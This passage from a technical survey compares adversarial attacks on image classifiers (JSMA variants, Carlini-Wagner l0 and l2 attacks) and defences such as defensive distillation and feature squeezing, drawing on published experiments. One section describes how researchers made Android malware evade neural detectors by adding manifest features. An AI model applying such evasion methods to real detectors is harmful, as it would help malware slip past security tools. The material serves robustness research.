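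This failure to finish the search does not show whether ImageNet classifiers resist changes to a few pixels. An implementation of JSMA-F could also avoid most of the computation by sorting the pixels by their target derivatives and taking the top two.

### Counting every class equally

JSMA-Z adds up the changes in all the non-target logits, giving each class equal weight regardless of how likely it is. In Carlini and Wagner's example, raising a pixel would increase the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack will not raise that pixel, even if the least likely class has no real chance of becoming the label.

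The opposite mistake is possible too. Take the earlier three-class example, where the true class has a logit of 8, the target 5 and the third class 1, and consider two pairs of pixels:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the true class's logit | −0.5 | +2 |
| Change in the target's logit | +1 | +1 |
| Change in the third class's logit | +1.5 | −4 |
| Gap between true class and target (3 at the start) | 1.5 | 4 |
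| β in JSMA-Z | +1 | −2 |
| Decision in JSMA-Z | Reject | Accept |

JSMA-Z rejects pair A because the third class gains, even though the pair halves the gap. It accepts pair B, which widens the gap, because the third class loses so much, although that class was already far behind.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks*, correct this by multiplying each non-target class's derivative by that class's current probability. They call the result Weighted JSMA. The weights come from differentiating the logarithm of the target's probability:

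∂ log Fₜ / ∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) × ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ Fₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

F stands for probabilities, Z for logits and t for the target class, and the sum runs over all other classes k. A class with almost no probability has almost no effect on the sum. In the example, the true class has a weight of 0.952 and the third class has a weight of 0.001. The weighted sum is −0.47 for pair A and +1.90 for pair B, so Weighted JSMA accepts A and rejects B.

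JSMA-F already includes these weights, because differentiating the softmax produces them. Its disadvantage is that the derivatives can become extremely small when the network is very confident.

### Using a slope to predict a full step

A derivative describes how a score responds to a very small change in a pixel, but JSMA uses derivatives to choose pixels that it then raises all the way to 1. They predict the effect of this larger change reliably only if the score rises at a steady rate along the way.

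In the AND network, the derivative can badly mispredict the effect of a large change in an input. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the derivative for the second input is small, so a saliency map would rank that input low. Yet raising it to 1 takes the output from about 0 to about 1. As the second input rises from 0.37 to 0.43, the output rises at an average rate of 14 per unit of input. At that rate, raising the input from 0.4 to 1 would add more than 8 to an output that cannot exceed 1. The problem is less severe for JSMA-Z because logits tend to change more steadily than probabilities, but logits still don't change linearly with the input.

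Pixels also differ in how much their values can change. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, yet JSMA scores it as if it could rise as much as a black pixel. The search that Papernot and colleagues describe begins with pixels that are already white, which it can't raise.

Taylor JSMA, the second variant from Combey and colleagues, keeps the class weights and also multiplies each derivative by the distance between the pixel and its maximum. A pixel at 0.9 with a derivative of 5 scores 0.5, while a pixel at 0.2 with a derivative of 3 scores 2.4 and is the better choice. This multiplication accounts for how far each pixel can move, but the method still assumes that the slope stays constant over that distance.

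Combey and colleagues tested the three methods on every test image that their networks had labelled correctly, trying all nine targets and allowing at most 56 rounds. The means include only successful attempts, and the CIFAR-10 figures count channel values.

| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.3% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, mean number changed | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
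| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, mean number changed | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |

Class weights account for most of the improvement in success. The averages probably understate the advantage of the two variants, because they include difficult cases where plain JSMA failed.

Plain JSMA's 87.3% success rate on MNIST is about ten points below the original result, although both teams used a LeNet design and the same pixel limit. Combey and colleagues attribute the gap to their better-trained network, which labelled 99.98% of its training images correctly, against 98.93% for the original. When they trained a second, less accurate network and attacked it on the first 1,000 test images, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time. The well-known 97% therefore depends on how the original network was trained, and even a small difference in training can change it considerably.

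Both variants need fewer rounds than JSMA, but they still require a lot of computation because they search over pairs of pixels. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that neither scales to large images.

### Attacking without a target

JSMA needs a target label, and some labels are much harder to reach than others. Wiyatno and Xu remove this requirement in two ways. One is an untargeted version that tries to lower the true class's score. When it brightens pixels, it uses the map that JSMA normally uses for darkening them, computed for the true class. This selects pixels that, when brightened, lower the true class's score and raise the others. The attack stops as soon as the network gives any wrong label.

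In every round, Maximal JSMA scores both brightening and darkening for each pair of pixels and every class, then makes the change with the highest score. It also records earlier changes so that it does not switch the same pixel back and forth.

The table gives the mean number of values changed, counting each colour channel separately on CIFAR-10. The targeted results are for the easiest label, the one that took the fewest rounds. Wiyatno and Xu obtained these figures from networks trained on the output probabilities of an earlier network, with no defence in place. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

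| Version | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising pixels | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| Untargeted, raising pixels | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

Wiyatno and Xu conclude that the maximal version performs well compared with the others on all their datasets. It changes the fewest pixels on MNIST, but the targeted attack with probabilities changes fewer on CIFAR-10. The maximal version has a clearer advantage in that nobody has to choose a target or direction. Considering more options in each round does not guarantee a better final result, because the attack still picks whichever pair of pixels looks best at the time.

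They also tried steps of 0.1 and let no pixel change by more than 0.5. On MNIST, the maximal attack with probabilities then changed an average of 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, and the mean l2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Smaller steps therefore bring JSMA closer to an l2 attack, but it loses the small pixel count it was designed to achieve.

### Features that are either present or absent

JSMA's full steps suit data whose features have only two values, though setting a pixel to pure white is a crude change to a photograph. Malware detectors, for example, often describe an app as a list of features, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. Changing k of these features gives an l0 distance of k and an l2 distance of √k, so the change that is smallest in one norm is also smallest in the other. JSMA's full steps always produce a valid list, whereas a gradual search like the Carlini-Wagner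 l2 attack would pass through values such as 0.3 that correspond to no real app.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to this kind of data. They trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. DREBIN has 545,333 features, including the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, but an average app has only 48 of them.

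The altered app must still run and do its harmful work, which *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) identifies as a major difference from attacking images. Grosse and colleagues therefore added features but never removed any. They added them only to the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and permissions, because each addition there takes one line and does not interfere with the rest of the program. They allowed at most 20 additions, which keeps an average app within the usual range for the collection.

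In each round, the attack adds the single feature with the largest derivative for the "harmless" class. It uses probabilities, so it needs only one derivative per feature and doesn't have to search pairs of features. The manifest accounts for about 234,000 features, which would form some 27 billion pairs.

Across 35 combinations of network size and training mix, the attack made the networks label between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware as harmless. The average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. Grosse and colleagues report a typical success rate of 60% to 80%, which is lower than JSMA's on digits, but the attacker had far fewer permitted changes. Success depended heavily on the detector's features. When they trained networks only on manifest features, all of which the attacker could add, the success rate reached 99% in the worst case, compared with about 62% for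 the ordinary network.

Full steps also make the derivative less reliable. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and check the derivative again, but a binary feature has to change from 0 to 1 in one step. Grosse and colleagues note that they would ideally keep each change small, because the gradient may shift during a larger change, which may then move the network's output in the wrong direction.

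## What do the two attacks find on the same classifier?

On one MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack reached a random target at a mean distance of 1.76, and JSMA-Z did so by changing 56 pixels. These numbers have different units, and the attacks differ in both norm and search method, so a direct comparison can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the search.

Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack is a control. It minimises the same distance as JSMA, so any difference between their results comes from how they search. It uses the l2 attack to search, so its results differ from the l2 attack's mostly because of the norm.

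### An l0 attack built from the l2 attack

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of changed pixels directly, because the count jumps by whole numbers and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner get around this by running the l2 attack many times on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the l2 attack on the allowed pixels. If it fails, stop and return the last adversarial example.
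3. Estimate how much each pixel contributed, by multiplying its change by the gradient of the loss f at the adversarial example.
4. Reset the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, forbid any further change to it, and return to step 2.

In the two-pixel example from the l2 attack, the gap between the true class and the target was 3 − 4a − 3b, and the l2 attack closed it with a = 0.48 and b = 0.36. The first pixel contributed 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 and the second only 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, so the l0 attack fixes the second at its original value. The next run can change only the first pixel, and raises it to 0.75. Fixing that pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns one changed pixel. This lowers the l0 distance from 2 to 1 but raises the l2 distance from 0.6 to 0.75. JSMA would set both pixels to full brightness, at an l2 distance of 1.41.

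Step 3 uses the gradient because a large change to a pixel can have little effect on the classifier's output. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels only by the size of their change, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

The l0 attack shrinks a set of pixels, while JSMA grows one. The l0 attack therefore removes pixels only after a complete, successful attack, and the remaining pixels can readjust to compensate. JSMA has to choose its first pair of pixels while the image is still far from the decision boundary. But the l0 attack is greedy too. It never restores a pixel it has removed, so it stops at a set from which it can drop no more pixels, even though a smaller set may exist.

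Running the l2 attack hundreds of times from scratch would be slow, so each run starts from the previous solution, and the constant c starts very low and doubles until the run succeeds. Carlini's released program, *l0_attack.py* (2016), also saves time by fixing several pixels per round, about six when 400 pixels still differ and one or two near the end.

### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

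Carlini and Wagner ran all these attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Their networks were small, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones before the output. The MNIST network labelled 99.5% of digits correctly. The CIFAR-10 network had overfitted its training images and labelled only 80% of test images correctly, when the best networks of the time reached 95%. The results are best read as a record of how two search methods compared on old networks.

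The rows for l0 attacks give the mean number of changes, and the last row gives the mean l2 distance.

| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner l0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
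| Carlini-Wagner l2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, except that JSMA-Z failed in 2% of cases with the hardest MNIST targets. Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of changed pixels, which is one reason JSMA changed more pixels on average in their tests than the 32 in its original tests. For the hardest targets, JSMA-Z changed 180 pixels, or 23% of the image, compared with the original cap of 112.

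For random targets, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack on MNIST, and between four and eight times as many on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested the MNIST network with JSMA-Z alone would report that an attacker needs 56 pixels on average, when 16 are enough. The overstatement could be larger, since 16 is only an upper bound on the number needed. On MNIST, the gap also widened with the difficulty of the target. JSMA-Z needed a little over twice as many pixels for the easiest targets and more than five times as many for the hardest, as one would expect of a method that can't revise its early choices.

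The result also depended a good deal on whether JSMA used logits (JSMA-Z) or probabilities (JSMA-F). JSMA-F did better than JSMA-Z on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, where it needed nearly twice as many changes for random targets.

### Whether the colour counts match

The CIFAR-10 ratios depend on whether Carlini and Wagner counted pixels, as they normally do, or channel values, as JSMA does. Carlini's program counts pixels by default, and its option to count channels is marked "not recommended". Carlini and Wagner scored attacks both ways, but their table has only one figure per attack, with no unit.

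If JSMA's counts of 58 and 110 were channel values and the l0 attack's 13 were pixels, JSMA might have changed as few as 20 and 37 pixels, and the ratios could drop to about 1.5 and 2.8. MNIST images are grey-scale, with one value per pixel, so the threefold gap is more reliable than the eightfold one.

A later experiment makes it unlikely that a counting error explains the whole CIFAR-10 gap. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) attacked a more accurate CIFAR-10 network (94.8%) and reported every l0 distance as a share of pixels. On 100 images, JSMA changed 7.9% of pixels, about four times the 1.9% changed by the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack.

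Combey and colleagues found a smaller difference. On their CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack changed 25 values on average, and plain JSMA changed 46. But JSMA had a cap and failed on 15% of attempts, which are left out of its average. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on about 0.1%. Its average comes from only 100 images, because making nine adversarial examples took more than an hour and a half.

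Combey and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs of German traffic signs. Plain JSMA changed 20.7 values on average, their Taylor variant 15.9, and the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack 13.6. The Taylor variant still never removes a pixel from its set, so better scoring of the candidates closed about two thirds of the gap by itself, although the success rates differed slightly, at 91%, 97% and 98%. JSMA's weakness seems to come more from how it ranks pixels than from only adding them. The Taylor variant took 11 minutes for all the images, and the Carlini-Wagner attack took about three days.

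### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a standard network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. JSMA needed too much computation to run there, but their own l0 attack succeeded on every image. On average, it changed 48 pixels (about 0.05% of the image) for the easiest targets, 410 (about 0.5%) for random targets and 5,200 (about 6%) for the hardest.

Changing 48 of 89,401 pixels was enough to fool the classifier for the easiest labels, so JSMA's recorded success rate of 0% doesn't show that the classifier was robust to changes in a few pixels. The share of pixels needed was also smaller than on MNIST, where 16 pixels make up 2% of the image.

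### An l2 distance is not a pixel count

The three datasets rank differently in the two norms. From MNIST to ImageNet, the average number of pixels changed for a random target rises from 16 to 410, while the l2 distance falls from 1.76 to 0.96. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the pixel count stays about the same, but the l2 distance falls by a factor of five.

The mathematical link between the norms is weak. Each value can change by at most 1, so changing k values gives an l2 distance of at most √k. If the smallest l2 distance for a digit were 1.76, an attacker would have to change at least four pixels, because 1.76² is about 3.1. The Carlini-Wagner l0 attack needed 16 on average. For the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.33, the same calculation gives a minimum of one value, which is already true of any successful attack. Even the minimum of four is uncertain, because the l2 distance an attack finds can be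 larger than the true minimum.

Xu and colleagues measured each attack's adversarial examples in all three norms. In the figures below, each attack tries to make the classifier choose the next class in the list, so it must label an image of a 4 as a 5. The distances are means over 100 images.

| | Success rate | Pixels changed | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner l2 | 99% | 44.0% | 2.87 | 0.66 |
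| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner l0 | 100% | 4.7% | 4.54 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 71% | 4.7% | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner l2 | 100% | 76.8% | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner l0 | 100% | 1.9% | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 100% | 7.9% | 4.95 | 0.90 |

The Carlini-Wagner l0 and l2 attacks share a search method, so the difference between their results is roughly the effect of the choice of norm. On CIFAR-10, minimising l0 instead of l2 cut the number of changed pixels by a factor of 40 and made the l2 distance seven times larger. On MNIST, it cut the number of changed pixels by a factor of about nine and increased the l2 distance by 58%.

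On CIFAR-10, JSMA's examples have larger perturbations than those of the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack under all three norms. The choice of norm therefore can't explain the difference, which must come from how the attacks search for examples.

Both l0 attacks changed an average of 4.7% of pixels on MNIST, but this tie makes JSMA look better than it was, because JSMA failed on 29% of the images and its average covers only the rest. The Carlini-Wagner attacks also had a harder task. Their examples fooled the networks with an average confidence of about 98% or more, compared with 75% on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10 for JSMA. A search that stops at the decision boundary would end near 50%, so Xu and colleagues must have required the Carlini-Wagner examples to cross it by a wide margin, which takes a larger change.

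### How the perturbations look

Carlini and Wagner found that the l0 attack's changes to digits were visible, while almost none of the l2 attack's were. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, an l0 attack alters only 0.04% of an image's pixels, but the altered pixels stand out clearly.

A better search, which changes fewer pixels, also makes the image look less like the target class. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a completely black image, it drew digits that a person could recognise for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their l0 attack, and none of the results was recognisable. The network classified images as the target digit even when no digit was legible, so JSMA's legible digits came partly from the extra pixels it changed.

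Simple image filters reveal the difference in texture. Xu and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white, which removes faint changes and keeps strong ones. The network then labelled 83% of the l2 examples correctly and none of the Carlini-Wagner l0 examples. It also labelled 50% of the JSMA examples correctly, but it had been right on 27% of them before the rounding. A 3 by 3 median filter, which removes isolated bright dots by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored 51% of the l2 examples, 67% of the Carlini-Wagner l0 examples and 82% of the JSMA examples.

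On CIFAR-10, rounding each channel to 16 levels restored the correct label for 84% of the l2 examples, but only 7% and 23% of the two kinds of l0 example. The median filter did about equally well on all three. The attacks did not account for the filters, so these results help characterize the perturbations but are weak evidence about security. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger attacks easily evaded a detector built from such filters.

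### Are l2 adversarial examples different in kind?

Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, argue that images produced by l2 attacks have a property that clean images lack. They measure an image's input sensitivity, which is the l2 length of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels, treating the network's predicted label as correct. They show that sensitivity tends to rise as an image approaches the boundary between two classes. An l2 attack searches for the nearest adversarial example, so it stops close to a boundary, where sensitivity should be high.

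To test this, they trained one detector on the gradients and another on the images. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean image. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks here were untargeted and were not designed to evade the detectors.

| | Detector reading gradients | Detector reading pixels |
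|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner l2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet (20 classes), Carlini-Wagner l2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet (20 classes), PGD | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The l2 changes were too faint for the pixel detector to pick up, but they showed up in the gradients. PGD, used here with an l-infinity limit, showed the opposite pattern. On MNIST, the pixel detector caught both attacks almost perfectly.

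Li and colleagues attribute this contrast to the norm, but their two kinds of attack also differ in their aim. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget and ends far past the boundary. With two competing classes, input sensitivity equals the probability that the network gives to the losing class, multiplied by the length of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. At the boundary that probability is 0.5. If the attacker sets κ to 2, so that the target's logit must lead by 2, it falls to 0.12, and at κ = 10 it is about 0.00005. Raising κ in the same l2 attack should therefore remove most of the high sensitivity, though the attack would have to move the image farther. An l0 attack that stops as soon as the label flips should still produce examples with high sensitivity. Li and colleagues tested no l0 attack, but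 in the experiment of Xu and colleagues the classifier had low confidence on JSMA's examples, which suggests that they also lie near a boundary.

"Intrinsically" is too strong anyway, because attackers who knew about the combined detector could evade it. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack mostly failed, with success rates of 47% on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10. But the faster l2 attack of Rony and colleagues succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image when targeted, and its mean distance rose only from 0.45 to 0.62. When untargeted, it succeeded on 94% of MNIST digits, but the distance rose from 0.8 to 10.3, which left the digits visibly noisy. Li and colleagues hesitate to count the CIFAR-10 result as a success because the attack took 40 hours instead of one, but that is only about 14 seconds for each of the 10,000 images.

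### Sparsity and smoothness between l1 and l2

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared norms in smaller steps in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. The lp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 and p = 2 give the l1 and l2 norms. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, on nine networks and four image datasets. For every combination, they chose the budget that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. This made all the attacks equally damaging, which removes one common source of unfair comparison.

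They did not use the l0 count as their main measure of sparsity, because it treats an invisible change to a pixel like a complete flip. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is

(√N − l1/l2) / (√N − 1)

where N is the number of values and l1 and l2 are the perturbation's lengths in those norms. It is 0 when all values change equally and 1 when only one changes. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.05 scores 0, and flipping 32 pixels from black to white scores 0.83. Their other measure, the Gini index, is the one that economists use for unequal incomes. Three further measures capture smoothness, two of them by blurring or filtering the perturbation and checking how much it changes.

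Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. It peaked near 1.3, though most researchers would expect the peak at 1. Duhme and colleagues recommend a p between 1.3 and 1.5 as the best compromise. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, and most transformers, a newer type of network, did best at 1.4 to 1.5.

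That recommendation depends on rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1 and weighting all five equally. No people judged the images, so it is unclear whether a perturbation at p = 1.4 is harder to see than one at p = 2. The study also has no direct results for JSMA or either Carlini-Wagner attack. Its l2 perturbations come from a fixed-budget method, and it tests no norm below l1, which leaves out l0.

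Sparsity peaks unexpectedly instead of continuing to rise towards p = 1, and Duhme and colleagues give a switch of search algorithm as the main reason. They used l1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger p. Even at p = 1.01, where the norm is almost the same as l1, the perturbations from Auto-Frank-Wolfe differed noticeably in sparsity from those l1-APGD found at p = 1. The paper contradicts itself once on which algorithm gives the sparser result, but by its pixel counts it is Auto-Frank-Wolfe on most networks.

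## Why have some defences stopped one attack and not the other?

A defence that stops JSMA but not the Carlini-Wagner attacks may make a network resist changes to a few pixels, or it may only disable JSMA's method of finding those changes. Defensive distillation cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST to under 1%, but only by disabling this search. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs for an image before and after filtering, did treat sparse and faint changes differently.

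### How defensive distillation enlarges the logits

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, with a small network learning from the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence that uses two networks of the same size. It adds a temperature T to the softmax, which divides every logit:

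probability of class i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(Zⱼ/T)

The developer then follows four steps:

1. Train a first network with T set high, for example at 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same T and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at the same T.
4. Set T to 1 and use the second network.

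In the earlier example, logits of 8, 5 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001. At T = 100, the same logits give 0.345, 0.334 and 0.321. To be as confident as before, the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger, such as 800, 500 and 100. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this growth on MNIST, where the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

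Step 4 removes the division by T, but the logits stay large. The second class in the example now has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. The usual 32-bit format can't hold positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero.

Papernot and colleagues expected distillation to make the network less sensitive to its input. They showed that a higher T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay the same, and argued that the weights would keep this lower sensitivity after T returned to 1. They said this argument needed further formal analysis. However, training enlarges the logits to make up for the higher T. Papernot and colleagues measured gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller after distillation on CIFAR-10, but a softmax with very large logits produces tiny gradients whether or not the network has become more robust.

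Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so it cannot move a decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, the gap between the true class and the target would become 300 − 400a − 300b. That gap still reaches zero at a = 0.48 and b = 0.36, which is the same l2 distance of 0.6.

### Why both versions of JSMA failed

Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn and changing at most 112 values. The table gives JSMA's success rate.

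| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, so the defence looked almost free.

Papernot and colleagues used JSMA-F, which ranks pixels by the derivative of the target's probability. That derivative is the probability, Fₜ, multiplied by a weighted sum of the logits' derivatives. If the computer has rounded Fₜ to zero, the product is zero for every pixel, however strongly that pixel affects the target's logit, so JSMA-F cannot rank the pixels. This rounding happens easily in the 32-bit format they used for their calculations.

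JSMA-Z uses the logits, so its derivatives do not vanish, but Carlini and Wagner report that it also failed. They say it failed because it weights every class equally, however unlikely the class is, and argue that distillation makes this flaw worse by enlarging the logits.

Larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. If distillation multiplied every logit by 100, it would also multiply α and β by 100 for every pair of pixels. Their signs and the ranking of the pairs would stay the same, so JSMA-Z would choose the same pairs. Distillation must also alter how the logits change relative to one another, but Carlini and Wagner do not show how.

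### Repairing the saliency map

Carlini and Wagner (2016) made three changes to JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which brought the probabilities and their derivatives back to a usable size. They also ranked pixels by α − β instead of −α × β, and picked one pixel at a time instead of searching over pairs.

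With probabilities, β is always −α, so the new ranking is 2α, which is nearly what JSMA-F already uses. Dividing by T therefore probably accounts for most of the attack's improvement.

On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels, which Carlini and Wagner count as 4.7% of the image. JSMA had succeeded only 0.45% of the time at that temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the network with a slightly smaller learning rate, but it had the same design and similar accuracy. Both attacks change a few pixels by a large amount, so the l0 norm cannot explain the difference. Adversarial examples with few changed pixels still existed after distillation, but JSMA had failed to find them.

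The repaired attack did slightly worse on an ordinary network, succeeding 86% of the time by changing 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so this difference doesn't mean that distillation weakened the network.

### The Carlini-Wagner attacks on distilled networks

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack needed no changes because its loss uses logits and its search over the constant c adapts to their size. In the enlarged two-pixel example, c = 0.0024 gives the same solution that c = 0.24 gave before the enlargement.

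Carlini and Wagner's three attacks all succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives mean distances for random targets.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l0 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, l0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for the pixel counts, which rose by less than a fifth, but it understates the l2 result on CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by about 80%. The distilled network may be somewhat harder to fool with faint changes, or the attack may have been worse at finding the smallest changes that fool it. Either way the protection is small, since an l2 distance of 0.60 is equivalent to shifting every value in the image by about three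 brightness levels out of 255.

If higher temperatures protected networks, distances should increase with temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and mean l2 distance. JSMA's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose over the same range.

Distillation also stopped some older l2 attacks, including the one that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. That attack relies on cross-entropy, whose gradient vanished along with the softmax's. It worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on logits. Whether distillation stopped an attack therefore depended on whether the attack needed the softmax's gradient, not on its norm, though JSMA-Z is an exception. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step under an l-infinity limit, is another exception. Dividing the logits by T did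 not make it work again, and Carlini and Wagner say that they cannot explain why.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They generated adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network with a high κ, which makes the misclassification more confident, and tested those images on a distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it. κ = 20 had been enough for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

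Researchers use the term gradient masking for a defence that makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Xu and colleagues and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) both classify defensive distillation as gradient masking.

### Feature squeezing and the shape of a change

Feature squeezing simplifies the image without changing the network. Xu and colleagues call each simplifying filter a squeezer. Their two main squeezers are rounding, which reduces the colour depth, and the median filter.

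Rounding each pixel to black or white erases any change to a black pixel that stays below the cut-off of 0.5, but it cannot undo a full flip to white. A 3 by 3 median filter removes a lone white dot, because the middle of nine values stays black until five of them are white. It is much less suited to removing a faint change that shifts a whole neighbourhood the same way, because the middle value shifts too.

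The size of the window also matters. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues keep the larger one, so two white pixels side by side can survive. On MNIST, the 2 by 2 filter restored the correct label for 39% of the Carlini-Wagner l0 examples, compared with 67% for the 3 by 3 filter.

Xu and colleagues used the squeezers to build a detector. It runs the network on the original image and on the squeezed one, and adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The score is 0 if the lists match, and 2 if the network gives one label a probability of 1 for the original image and a different label a probability of 1 for the squeezed one. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold. They chose the threshold using a set of ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it. A combined detector uses several squeezers and takes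 the highest score.

The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that each version caught. The attacks targeted the next class in the list, and each figure is based on only about 30 to 55 images.

| | Carlini-Wagner l2 | Carlini-Wagner l0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black or white | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |
| MNIST, 3 by 3 median | 81.5% | 88.9% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, combined | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |
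| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 93.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 median | 97.9% | 98.1% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 100% | 98.1% | 83.7% |

The 16-level row is the best evidence that the norm mattered. The two Carlini-Wagner attacks share a search method, and both fooled the network with about 98% confidence. Yet the detector caught 94% of the l2 examples and 19% of the l0 ones. The median filter was less selective, and on CIFAR-10 it caught both kinds equally well.

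JSMA's results are harder to interpret because its examples had low confidence. On MNIST, rounding to black or white leaves JSMA's white dots in place, but the detector still caught every example. Its threshold was 0.0005, so it flagged even a tiny shift in the probabilities, and these shift easily for an example near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, low confidence probably helped JSMA avoid detection. The threshold for 16 levels was 0.79, and a target probability of 43% cannot fall as far as one of 98%. Rounding restored the correct label for 23% of JSMA's examples, but the detector flagged only 4%. JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack work in the same norm, so the contrast between them reflects where each search stops.

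### Attackers who know about the filters

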